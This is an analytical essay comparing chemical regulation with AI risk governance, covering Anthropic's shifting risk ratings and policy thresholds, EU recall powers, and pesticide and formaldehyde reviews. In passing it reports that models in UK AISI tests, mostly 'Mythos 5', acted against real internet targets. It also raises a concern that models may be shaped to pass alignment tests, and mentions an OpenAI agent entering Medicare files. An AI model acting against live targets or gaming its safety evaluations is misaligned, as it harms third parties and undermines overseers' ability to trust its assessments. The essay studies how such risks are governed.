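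The August rating reflected a real change in Anthropic's assessment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The most important, according to the cybersecurity blog, came from tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran between 25 and 28 July, in which models had internet access and fewer safeguards than usual. In 10 of 122 runs, a model acted against real targets on the live internet, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its report on 14 August. The report officially covers the period up to 15 July, but the policy allows it to include later information.

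Anthropic wrote that its formal arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but that it had chosen "low" because it had become less certain. This is a reasonable way to treat new evidence that nobody has fully examined, and it resembles applying an additional uncertainty factor in a chemical assessment. Toxicologists publish the size of that factor, but Anthropic's ratings have no strict definitions, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic thought the risk had doubled or risen tenfold.

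Mythos 5 appears in both the June and August rows. Its weights were the same in both months, but the rating went up, which helps to distinguish a change in the assessment from a change in the model. The comparison is imperfect because the August rating also covers Model 2, which is somewhat more capable. However, Anthropic gave the incidents, not Model 2, as its reason for the higher rating.

The same distinction applies to later models. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5, released in July, and "low" for Opus 5.5, released in September. The company had changed its general view in August, and would perhaps have rated Opus 5 as "low" too if it had assessed it again. A reader of the two system cards could therefore easily conclude, perhaps wrongly, that Opus 5.5 was more dangerous. Publishing a second rating for Opus 5 would have shown whether the models themselves differed,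 as the 52 does in the table of test scores.

Anthropic's explanation did not persuade thezvi, who thinks the arguments never supported "very low". The company divides the total risk into parts and rates one of them, misalignment that somebody causes deliberately, as "low", so the total can't be lower than that. He agrees that the risk is at least "low" and is inclined to call it "medium".

### Outside reviews of the reassessment

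METR (2026) published two versions of its criticism of the February report's section on automated research. The first deals with the report as METR received it, and the second with the changes METR expected Anthropic to make in response. METR recommends the first, which preserves a public record of what it found wrong with the original. If METR had published only the second, readers might have thought Anthropic's case was sound from the beginning.

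The August report includes a review by Claude. According to thezvi, one concern in the review is that Anthropic may have shaped its models to do well on the tests it uses to check their alignment. A model is a strange choice to review an assessment of closely related models, but the review pointed out a weakness that thezvi had also noticed.

In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or to veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the process, but Anthropic's power to block publication still made the review less independent.

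Anthropic's policy sets better terms for what it calls a full external review. The reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report and can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. But the policy requires such a review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. When the August report came out, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for a full external review of it.

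## Turning a revised assessment into a changed decision

A new scientific conclusion changes a legal limit, permit or safeguard only if someone with the authority to change it does so. That person usually has to consider more than the science. Companies that lose out may then challenge the change in court.

### What stands between a finding and a rule

Most chemical laws separate the people who assess a risk from those who decide what to do about it. For example, EFSA set the new guidance value for bisphenol A, but the European Commission adopted the ban. EPA does both jobs, though career scientists usually write its assessments and political appointees sign its rules. Scientists can report an unwelcome result more freely if they don't have to defend the cost of acting on it, but the officials who receive that result can accept it and still do nothing.

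The decision also depends on what the law asks. American laws set different tests for the same chemical:

- EPA can keep a limit on pesticide residues in food only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". The cost to farmers normally doesn't count.
- For a pesticide's other effects, such as those on workers and wildlife, EPA weighs the risks against the benefits.
- For industrial chemicals, EPA must ignore costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, but consider them when it writes the rule to reduce that risk.

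A finding that makes a pesticide illegal on apples may therefore leave it legal on golf courses.

Courts check whether the regulator applied the test the law requires. When EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, scientists had known for decades that asbestos causes cancer. An appeals court still overturned most of the ban in 1991, because the law required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would work, and EPA had not shown that milder measures would fail. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, and EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported, in 2024.

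Courts usually leave the toxicology to experts, but in 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification of titanium dioxide powder as a suspected carcinogen because the experts had used the wrong particle density when assessing a rat study.

Companies that have already invested in a product have a reason to fight a ban or restriction. If a product earns €50 million a year and a lawsuit costs €5 million, suing to delay a ban by a year is worth the cost even if the company expects to lose. Customers have also invested in the products they use. A cannery has to replace its linings, and a business that has built its software around one AI model has to retest everything with another.

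In AI development, the same company usually assesses a model's risks and decides how to respond. The European Commission's Code of Practice tries to partly separate these roles within the company. One way to comply is to have risk monitored by an executive who does not also run research or product development. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's experts draft each Risk Report and other staff criticise it before the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on other companies' models posing similar risks.

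### Chlorpyrifos: two courts and one insecticide

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that blocks an enzyme nerves need. EPA based its limits on the dose that measurably reduces this enzyme's activity in the blood. By 2007, research on children, including a Columbia University study of mothers and babies in New York, suggested that lower doses might harm the developing brain. That September, two environmental groups petitioned EPA to revoke every limit on chlorpyrifos residues in food. Without a limit, any residue makes a crop illegal to sell, so revocation would end the insecticide's use on food.

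EPA had still not given a final answer in 2015, when a federal appeals court in San Francisco ordered it to decide. The agency proposed revocation that autumn, and in November 2016 its revised assessment again found that people's exposure was too high. Less than five months later, under a new administrator, it denied the petition without producing a new assessment. It argued that the science on brain development was unsettled and that it could keep studying the question until October 2022, the deadline for its scheduled review.

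The same court rejected this argument in April 2021. The law lets EPA keep a limit only if EPA finds it safe, so uncertainty was a reason to revoke the limits rather than to wait. EPA revoked them all that August, effective February 2022, though golf courses could still use chlorpyrifos.

Growers and a manufacturer then sued in a different appeals court. They relied on a December 2020 document in which EPA had proposed that farmers in certain regions could keep using the insecticide on 11 crops, including sugar beet, apples and soybeans, without exposing people to too much of it. In November 2023 that court struck down the revocation because EPA had not properly considered this option. The ruling restored all the limits, including those for crops on which EPA had not thought the insecticide safe to use.

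The two judgments are compatible. The first court ruled that EPA could not keep limits it had not found safe, and the second ruled that it could not revoke limits without considering whether some were safe. Neither decided how toxic chlorpyrifos is. Keeping the limits for only the 11 crops might have satisfied both courts. EPA argued that it could not assume restrictions on use that were not yet on the labels. The first court's 60-day deadline left little time to arrange those restrictions.

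In December 2024 EPA proposed to revoke every chlorpyrifos limit except those for the 11 crops, and expected this to cut use by about 70 per cent from historical levels. The proposal came more than 17 years after the petition and was close to what EPA had suggested in 2020. In 2025 the countries in the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, agreed to phase out chlorpyrifos with exemptions for some crops, but the United States is not a party.

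### Formaldehyde: new data or a new reading

The glues in plywood and many other products give off formaldehyde, a gas. EPA finished its risk evaluation of formaldehyde around the end of 2024 and found an unreasonable risk to health, mainly for workers. That finding required the agency to propose restrictions within one year and complete them within two. In December 2025, as the first deadline approached, EPA instead proposed to change the evaluation.

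The main change concerned cancer at low doses. The earlier evaluation assumed that risk falls in proportion to exposure and reaches zero only at zero exposure. Suppose that breathing 100 micrograms per cubic metre throughout a career causes 10 extra cancers among 10,000 workers. Under that assumption, 10 micrograms causes one extra cancer and 1 microgram causes a tenth of one. If there is a threshold at 50 micrograms, both lower exposures cause none. EPA proposed to assume a threshold, and argued that a level low enough to prevent irritation of the eyes and airways would also prevent cancer. EPA still expected to find an unreasonable risk overall, but at higher concentrations than before.

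The change came mostly from reinterpreting existing data. Assessors had known for years about the studies of exposed workers and of rats with nasal tumours.

There is a serious scientific case for a threshold. The body makes formaldehyde itself, and the tumours in rats rise steeply only at concentrations that also damage the lining of the nose. The World Health Organization derived its indoor air guideline from irritation and considers the guideline low enough to prevent cancer too. EPA also pointed to outside reviewers who had criticised the straight-line calculation in 2024.

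The critics also have good arguments. EPA's cancer guidelines call for assuming that risk rises in a straight line with dose unless there is enough evidence for something else, and in 2023 a National Academies panel largely supported the assessment behind the calculation. EPA had also concluded that formaldehyde causes a form of leukaemia. Nobody knows how, so it is hard to be confident that preventing nasal irritation would prevent the leukaemia. The chemical industry had argued for a threshold for years, and by 2025 senior officials in EPA's chemicals office had previously worked for the industry's main trade association.

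A reversal within a year, after a change of government and without an important new study, needs a better explanation than a reversal that follows from new data, though these circumstances don't prove that the new reading is wrong.

### Saccharin: when concern falls

Reassessment can also show that a substance is safer than it seemed. In 1977, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin after Canadian researchers found bladder tumours in rats that had eaten large amounts of it. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label. IARC classified saccharin as possibly carcinogenic to humans.

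Later experiments showed that very high doses of sodium saccharin cause crystals to form in rats' urine, which injure the bladder lining. The lining's repeated regrowth can lead to cancer. This process depends on features of rat urine, such as its high concentration of calcium phosphate, that human urine does not share. IARC therefore moved saccharin to "not classifiable" in 1999.

Both the data on saccharin and the rules for using them were new. In 1997 IARC had convened experts to set out when assessors may disregard a tumour in animals because the mechanism that causes it does not operate in people. These criteria were general, and anyone could check whether saccharin met them, which made its downgrade easier to trust.

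The decisions followed at very different speeds. Congress repealed the warning label in December 2000, but EPA did not take saccharin off its list of hazardous wastes until 2010. Producers had a reason to keep pressing for both changes. When new evidence suggests that a chemical is more harmful than previously thought, a petition may depend on a campaign group with the money and patience to pursue it in court for 14 years.

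### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling an AI model

A developer that has signed the Code of Practice may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they no longer are, or foreseeably soon won't be, the European Commission lists what the developer must do "as necessary":

- **Restrict** the model, for example by changing its licence or limiting who may use it.
- **Withdraw** it, which means no longer supplying it.
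- **Recall** it, which also means taking it away from people who already have it.

The developer must also strengthen its safeguards and assess the risks again. Suppose the invented model now completes 61 of 100 tasks, just over the threshold of 60. The developer might limit the model's biology functions to approved laboratories while it improves the filters. If the filters fail their tests, the developer would have to stop offering the model.

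Recalling a model that runs on the developer's own servers is technically easy, because the developer can switch it off for everyone within minutes, whereas a food company has to find its tins in shops and kitchens. The difficulty for the AI developer is commercial, since customers may have no replacement ready.

The Code is strictest about material changes that the developer plans, which must wait for the new assessment. If outsiders find a dangerous jailbreak, the model can stay on the market while the developer updates its report, unless the developer judges the risk unacceptable. This distinction is reasonable because delaying a new feature leaves users with everything they already have. The AI Office may let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the developer must submit an interim report justifying its decision.

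Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before doing so it may open talks with the developer, and it can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. A developer that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

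These powers come from the Act, so they also apply to developers that have not signed the Code. But models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and withdrawing a model in the EU does not remove it from sale elsewhere.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy the file, run it offline and pass it on. The developer can delete the official download and change the licence for future users, but it cannot find the existing copies, switch them off or repair them. Any weakness that researchers discover later will remain in those copies permanently.

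Exposure to most chemical products falls after a ban, as growers use up their stocks of a weedkiller and shoppers eat the food in tins made before the ban. PFOA is an exception because it hardly breaks down. AI models differ from most chemicals in this respect, because a downloaded copy is not used up and people can keep running it after the model is withdrawn.

The European Commission accepts this in the Code, which requires developers to protect a model's weights against theft only until they publish or securely delete them. Models less capable than one whose weights are already public are exempt from all the security rules.

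Publishing a model's weights therefore requires a much wider safety margin than offering the same model online. A developer that keeps control of the weights needs a margin that lasts until it can next review the model and act, while one that publishes them has to allow for every improvement in prompts, tools and further training for as long as people keep copies. The danger may fall if defences improve, but the developer can't count on that. The Code suggests holding back the weights at first, which gives outsiders time to find problems while the developer can still fix them.

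### When the pledge changes

In the cases so far, either the rule stayed the same while the evidence changed, or an authority changed the rule because of the evidence. A company that writes its own policy can also change how much danger it accepts or what it promises to do about it. A model can therefore go from unacceptable to acceptable because the assessment of its danger changed, or because the company changed the threshold or pledge against which it judges that assessment.

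Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with a promise to delay a highly capable model in either of two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but this delay applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have good safeguards and has not yet matched those safeguards.

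Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the safeguards it might need later, such as security against the most capable state hackers, were probably impossible for any single company to provide alone.

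The policy also argues that if one developer paused while others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also rejected the easier option of defining its future safeguards so loosely that it could always comply.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with announcing the change before it broke the old commitment. He still thinks that it broke promises on which people had relied, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. In a follow-up post, thezvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

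The argument about competition is serious, but every developer can make it about the others. The new wording also reverses the effect of uncertainty. The old pledge required adequate safeguards before Anthropic could go ahead, so uncertainty favoured waiting. Now Anthropic has to wait only if it has clear evidence about its competitors, which it admits it will often lack. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would not stop if a competitor had already released a comparable model. The pledge itself is looser, because it also lets Anthropic continue if a competitor is close to having one.

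Anthropic still chose to pause after dropping the pledge. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This is good evidence against the critics' worst fear, that the company would never slow down. But because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can decide for itself when to resume.

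### When the threshold changes

Version 3.3 (May 2026) rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped a group such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. The weapon also had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19.

Under the newer wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the test is whether a model could replace scarce human expertise. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs would have to be able to use the model to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, without recruiting the leading specialist it would otherwise need, one of only a few hundred. The damage now needs only to be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

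A model that considerably speeds up such a team's work but can't replace the specialist could therefore cross the old threshold but not the new one. The new threshold also covers some models that the old one didn't, such as a model that can replace the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19.

Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". That is plausible, since "significantly help" could apply to a good search engine. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the company called the change a clarification rather than a substantive revision. Some models would get a different result after the change, which makes that description hard to accept.

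The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold. Together they give a ninefold gain, so compressing two such years into one would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

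Version 3.4, in July, added a second way to cross the threshold, which is if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also specified that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stays constant because other sources of progress have slowed.

By November, Anthropic had reportedly crossed the threshold anyway. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a claim by CASRAI, a research administration organisation, that the wording in Anthropic's stock market filing had changed from "may imminently meet" to "has met". The article is an AI-written summary checked by an editor, so it is weak evidence of the exact wording. If the claim is right, the July revision did not keep the company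 below the threshold for long.

Even a sound revision can look suspicious if a company narrows a security standard just before it first has to meet it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger protections, Anthropic decided that those protections did not need to stop sophisticated insiders. Its reason, which may well be right, was that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, not from the few employees able to steal a model.

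### Applying both rules to the same evidence

A developer or regulator can show the effect of a new yardstick by applying the old and new rules to the same evidence and publishing both results. Suppose the developer of the invented model raises its threshold from 60 tasks to 70:

| | Last year's result: 40 tasks | This year's result: 61 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold: 60 | Below | Above |
| New threshold: 70 | Below | Below |

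The developer could truthfully report "below the threshold" in both years, using the rule in force each time. Only the result in the top right corner shows that the model would have needed stronger safeguards under the old rule. The developer may have good reasons for the new threshold, but readers who see this result can judge those reasons knowing that the change removed the need for stronger safeguards.

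The check takes little extra work because the tests are already done. EPA could do the same for formaldehyde by listing which uses pose an unreasonable risk under a linear dose-response model and which do under a threshold model. For Anthropic's weapons threshold, assessors would have to apply both the old and new verbal definitions, and they might be unable to say whether a model met the old one. That result would also be worth publishing because it would support the company's claim that the old wording was too vague.

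Anthropic's Risk Reports are a natural place to compare how the old and new wordings apply to an actual model. The August 2026 edition has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, covering both thresholds (Anthropic). The policy's changelog explains how the July wording would treat a hypothetical slowdown, but it does not make this comparison.

### Keeping a record of what changed

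The growers in the chlorpyrifos case could win because EPA's December 2020 proposal was on the public record. Without that record, they would have had much more trouble showing that the agency had ignored a safer compromise. Anyone who wants to challenge or understand a revised decision needs the earlier version and the reasons for the change.

Under the European Commission's Code, each updated Model Report or safety framework must have a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why it changed. The company must give the AI Office access to the updated document, normally without redactions, within five business days of completing its own approvals, so a slow internal process delays that access. The Model Report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which let officials check whether they would have scored the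 answers the same way.

Developers must keep their documentation of evaluations and safeguards for at least 10 years after a model goes on the market. They must also track their key decisions about risk. The public sees far less, because developers need to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. Its policy page also links to marked-up drafts showing every deletion and insertion for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 (Anthropic). The page has no marked-up draft for version 3.0, which dropped the pledge. The changelog entry for that version is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate post. A marked-up draft of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but a table could show clearly what became of each old commitment.

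Anthropic keeps a better record of its safety goals. When it completes or substantially changes a goal, it archives the original text with the date the goal was set and the target date. For example, it set its goal for automated jailbreak-finding in February 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. Readers can compare the archived wording with the result the company announced in October and decide whether it met the goal.

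## How long revision takes in the two fields, and why

Chemical regulators usually take years to revise an assessment, while AI developers often take days or weeks. The table compares the time allowed with the time taken at each stage, using cases from the earlier sections and figures for whole programmes, up to October 2026.

| Stage | Case | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence reported | DuPont's data on PFOA in pregnant workers | 15 days | Nearly 20 years, and then from DuPont's opponent in court |
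| | AMVAC's thyroid study of DCPA | About 3 years | About 9 years |
| | OpenAI's agent in Medicare's files | 5 days, if the EU Code had applied | 10 to 40 days after discovery |
| Reopening decided | US petition against chlorpyrifos | No fixed limit | More than 9 years to a final answer |
| | AI Model Report whose justification has failed | "A reasonable amount of time" | Not public |
| Reassessment finished | EFSA on bisphenol A | No limit in law | More than 6 years |
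| | 22 US industrial chemicals, begun in December 2019 | 3 years, or 3½ with an extension | 4¾ to 6½ years for 12 of them; 10 unfinished |
| | 726 older US pesticide cases | 15 years, to October 2022 | 151 final decisions by the deadline |
| | OpenAI's cybersecurity rating of Astra | No limit | 25 days |
| | Anthropic's misalignment rating after the July 2026 tests | 3 to 6 months between reports | 17 days |
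| Decision changed | Rules for the first 10 US industrial chemicals | 2 years after the evaluation | 3¼ to 4 years for 5 of them; no final rule for the others |
| | EU ban on bisphenol A in food packaging | No limit in law | 20 months |
| | Limits on Astra's cybersecurity tools | No limit | Same day as the rating |

### Overdue reviews in the United States

US law gave EPA until 1 October 2022 to review every pesticide registered before October 2007. EPA grouped these pesticides into 726 cases. By the deadline it had made final decisions in 151 and interim decisions in 431, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary. Congress then moved the deadline to 1 October 2026. EPA (2023) blamed the delay on the pandemic, late data from manufacturers, lawsuits and the complexity of the remaining pesticides.

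The extra four years seem to have produced few final decisions. Center for Biological Diversity's *Opposition Grows to Farm Bill Provision That Postpones Overdue Pesticide Safety Reviews* (2026) still put the total at roughly 150 in April 2026. This is a round number from a campaign group, but The National Law Review's *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision* (2026) also reports that EPA has completed few reviews and needs another extension.

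EPA can restrict a pesticide through an interim decision, so counting only final decisions makes its record look worse than it is. In its first 15 years of reviews, EPA cancelled some or all uses in 120 cases. It also imposed new restrictions on 70 per cent of the conventional pesticides for which it had made an interim or final decision. Many cases still need work on endangered species and hormonal effects.

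Easier reviews tend to finish first. EPA completed its review of 4-CPA three days before the 2026 deadline. Growers use it indoors to restrict the roots of mung bean sprouts, so wildlife has little contact with it. The review of glyphosate, a very widely used weedkiller, was still under way that month.

A farm bill before Congress would extend EPA's review deadline to 2031. In November, The National Law Review's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) reported that Congress might instead extend it to 2032 before the end of the year. Thirty organisations want to extend it one year at a time, provided that EPA reviews at least 100 active ingredients a year. The 726 cases cover more than 1,100 ingredients, so even at 100 a year, a full round of reviews would take about 11 years.

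EPA's evaluations of industrial chemicals also run late. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), an audit for Congress, examined the first ten evaluations under the 2016 amendments to TSCA. EPA finished the initial planning on time but met only one of the later deadlines.

The next group took longer. EPA's *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA* lists 22 evaluations that began in December 2019. By October 2026, EPA had finished 12 of them in a median of six years, twice the normal limit. Nine of the other ten had reached the draft stage. For the tenth, on the flame retardant TPP, EPA had published only a plan, in August 2020.

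Lawsuits eventually forced EPA to work faster. Environmental groups sued over the delays, and so did the chemical industry's main trade association, which wanted results on two plastic softeners. *EPA agrees to new deadlines for overdue chemical reviews* (Borst, 2024) reported that EPA had tentatively agreed to finish all 22 evaluations by the end of 2026. Eight of the 12 completed evaluations came out in December 2024 or December 2025, when court deadlines fell.

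Court deadlines made a difference, but they can lead to rushed work. EPA published one of the remaining drafts in September 2026, leaving about three months to take comments and finish the evaluation.

Another group of five chemicals may have the same problem. EPA designated them for evaluation in December 2024, so the three-year limit ends in December 2027. But it has repeatedly postponed the deadline for companies to submit unpublished health studies. When EPA moved that deadline to May 2026, Freedhoff, Karakitsos and colleagues warned in *EPA Extends TSCA Reporting Submission Deadline for 16 Substances* (2025) that the delay could cause a cascade of missed deadlines. The National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) gives the new date as May 2027, which leaves EPA about seven months to use the studies.

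### Extensions and repeat requests in the EU

When a pesticide renewal runs late in the EU, the Commission extends the old approval. By the end of 2022 it had extended approval four times for glyphosate, five times for the fungicide boscalid and six times for the fungicide dimoxystrobin. Three environmental groups challenged the latest extensions, and on 19 November 2025 the EU's General Court ruled in their favour.

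*Plant protection products* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the rulings, which bar the Commission from extending approvals automatically. The Commission must work out how long each renewal needs and grant one extension of that length instead of a series of short ones. It must also check whether the manufacturer contributed to the delay, for example by submitting poor data. The court annulled the Commission's refusals to review the extensions, but not the extensions themselves.

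One long extension makes the Commission commit to a finishing date that others can hold it to, though it may look more generous to the manufacturer than several short ones. PAN Europe's *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides* claims that renewals can run up to ten years late and that the Commission has kept proposing extensions since the ruling. PAN Europe brought one of the three cases, so it is not a neutral source. The Commission's plan to end most expiry dates would remove the need for extensions but would not make any review faster.

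Under REACH, a review can take many years even if nobody misses a deadline. A member state evaluating a substance has 12 months to ask companies for more data, and another 12 months to reach a conclusion once the data arrive. In between, companies get 30 days to comment on the draft request. Other member states can also propose changes, and companies get another 30 days to comment on those. If the comments and negotiations take six months and the new study takes three years, the evaluation lasts five and a half years. If the study does not settle the question, the member state can ask for more data, according to *Evaluation*, a guide from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority. A second round of the same length would bring the total to about ten years.

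### AI tests finished in days

AI testing can be too fast. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Automation may speed up repeated tests, but it helps less with problems that nobody has thought to test for.

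*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators had a week or less to test two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The paper argues that evaluators with three weeks or less can use existing tests and prompts but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, which makes them more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

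This review describes current practice and did not compare one-week and four-week tests of the same model. Its findings are still consistent with what is known about elicitation. In the invented example, the model's score rose from 40 tasks to 52 when evaluators improved their method, and such improvements take time.

More time also has drawbacks. The developer has to provide staff to supervise the evaluators, and the release may be delayed. The model may also change so much during the 20 days that the evaluators' results no longer apply to the version on sale.

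Outside evaluators are limited by access as well as time. Most can send a model prompts and read its answers, but cannot look inside it or train it further. If they could see the probability that the model gives each possible next word, they could estimate some behaviours more accurately than by collecting answers. Deeper access might therefore partly make up for a short test. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to the size of the change, with basic access for a minor update and full access for a large gain in capability. However, the developer would first have to judge how large the change was, which is one of the things the evaluation is meant to measure.

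### Why chemical revisions take longer

Revision takes longer in chemical regulation partly because animal studies are slow. More money can't shorten a two-year rat study, and the laboratory also needs time to prepare the study and examine the tissues. EFSA waited three years for the American study of bisphenol A. An AI evaluator may be able to run hundreds of attempts at a task in a day.

Animal studies cannot explain most of the delay in American pesticide reviews. By September 2022, EPA had completed draft risk assessments for 94 per cent of the 726 cases but had made final decisions in only 21 per cent. The drafts did not cover endangered species, which explains part of the gap. Still, EPA had done much of the toxicology without reaching final decisions.

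The number of products matters more. To finish 726 cases in 15 years, EPA had to complete about one a week. EPA's pesticide office shrank from more than 900 full-time staff in 2004 to 520 in 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity. An AI developer releases a few major models a year and can put most of its evaluators on the next one.

EPA's pesticide office also handles company requests that are not safety reviews. In a presentation on the office's performance, Messina (2025) reported that the office cut one backlog of these requests from 12,962 to 8,140 in the year to September 2025. Many of the requests may be simple, but the drop is some evidence that the size of a backlog depends partly on what managers prioritize.

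Funding also affects how long revision takes. EPA relies partly on fees from manufacturers for its TSCA work, and a stopgap law extended its authority to charge them only to 11 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). AI developers pay for their own tests, so they don't have to wait for Congress, but the people judging the model then work for the company that wants to sell it.

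A pesticide usually stays on sale while its review is late, so the manufacturer has little reason to hurry. A developer with an unreleased AI model loses sales every day that testing continues. The companies' interest in sales therefore lengthens chemical reviews but shortens AI testing.

A company that wants a quick assessment may still have to wait if someone else has to do it. Manufacturers of new industrial chemicals in the United States can't start production until EPA has finished its review, which should take 90 days. GAO found that from 2017 to 2022 EPA typically met this limit less than 10 per cent of the time. OpenAI could rate Astra and restrict its tools on the same day because it didn't need anyone else's agreement.

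Litigation can undo years of a regulator's work. EPA began evaluating methylene chloride, a solvent, in December 2016, finished in June 2020 and issued restrictions in April 2024. In September 2026 an appeals court struck down both the restrictions and the finding of risk behind them (The National Law Review, *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026*, 2026). EPA then had to reconsider the case, almost ten years after starting it. The threat of such a defeat also gives an agency reason to spend longer on each evaluation, whereas AI developers have rarely had to defend a safety rating in court.

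Finally, an AI model may no longer be available when its assessors finish, whereas a molecule will be. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 sixteen months after Opus 4, with several other models in between. A three-year evaluation of Opus 4 that started on its release in May 2025 would end in May 2028, probably long after most customers had switched to newer models. If the best models' performance on some measure doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold (2^9) in those three years. A long study is more useful for a model whose weights are public, because people may run their copies for many years.

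Revision times in the two fields would differ even if both had perfect institutions, because biological effects take time to study and AI models are soon replaced. But once new evidence has arrived, institutions probably explain more of the delay in revising an assessment. Chemical regulators can act quickly when the law gives one body the power to do so, as EPA's emergency order against DCPA showed.

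### Where the comparison misleads

The AI times look shorter partly because they are counted from when the developer discovers a problem, and people may already have been exposed to it for months. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach 10 to 40 days after discovering it, but about three months after the agent entered the files. Anthropic's filters did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months.

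The AI cases are also a poor sample because they come mainly from companies' own announcements, which tend to cover reassessments the companies chose to carry out. EPA has to publish a list of its TSCA evaluations, so anyone can count the late ones. A fair comparison would need the AI Office's records of which Model Reports were due, when they arrived and how often developers had to correct them. Those records are not public.

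EFSA's reassessment was also larger than Anthropic's. EFSA reviewed hundreds of studies of bisphenol A, took public comments and answered them all. Anthropic changed one rating in a report it was already preparing, and did so before it had seen the transcripts of the tests that worried it. EFSA could probably also have finished in weeks if it only had to say whether new evidence made it less confident.

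Much of the difference in speed may be between companies and governments rather than between the two fields. AMVAC voluntarily stopped selling the pesticide DCPA months before EPA's emergency order, just as AI developers pause their own releases. AI regulation can also be slow, since EU law gives developers of models already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. If a developer went to court over a Commission order to withdraw a model, the case could last as long as one over a pesticide.

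### What AI evaluation could take from chemicals

The most important difference is that chemical regulators do not sell the products they assess. An independent assessor with the power to delay a release could ignore the developer's schedule. The main argument against this is that an understaffed assessor becomes a bottleneck, as EPA has. AI models would then wait months for review, or the law would have to allow their release without it. Outside assessors also increase the risk that secrets leak, although Charnock and colleagues think access controls used in other industries could reduce it. It would make sense to start independent assessment with the most capable models and with reassessments after serious incidents, where the developer has the strongest reason to play down the problem.

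AI developers could also have a duty to disclose worrying test results promptly, like the American duty to report evidence of substantial chemical risks. At present, the fixed deadlines for AI cover incidents. One objection is that officials could receive thousands of ambiguous results, because developers run so many tests. Another is that a report describing a jailbreak would help attackers if it leaked. A developer might also test less to have less to report. This last problem is the most serious, and a reporting duty would work properly only if developers also had to do a minimum amount of testing.

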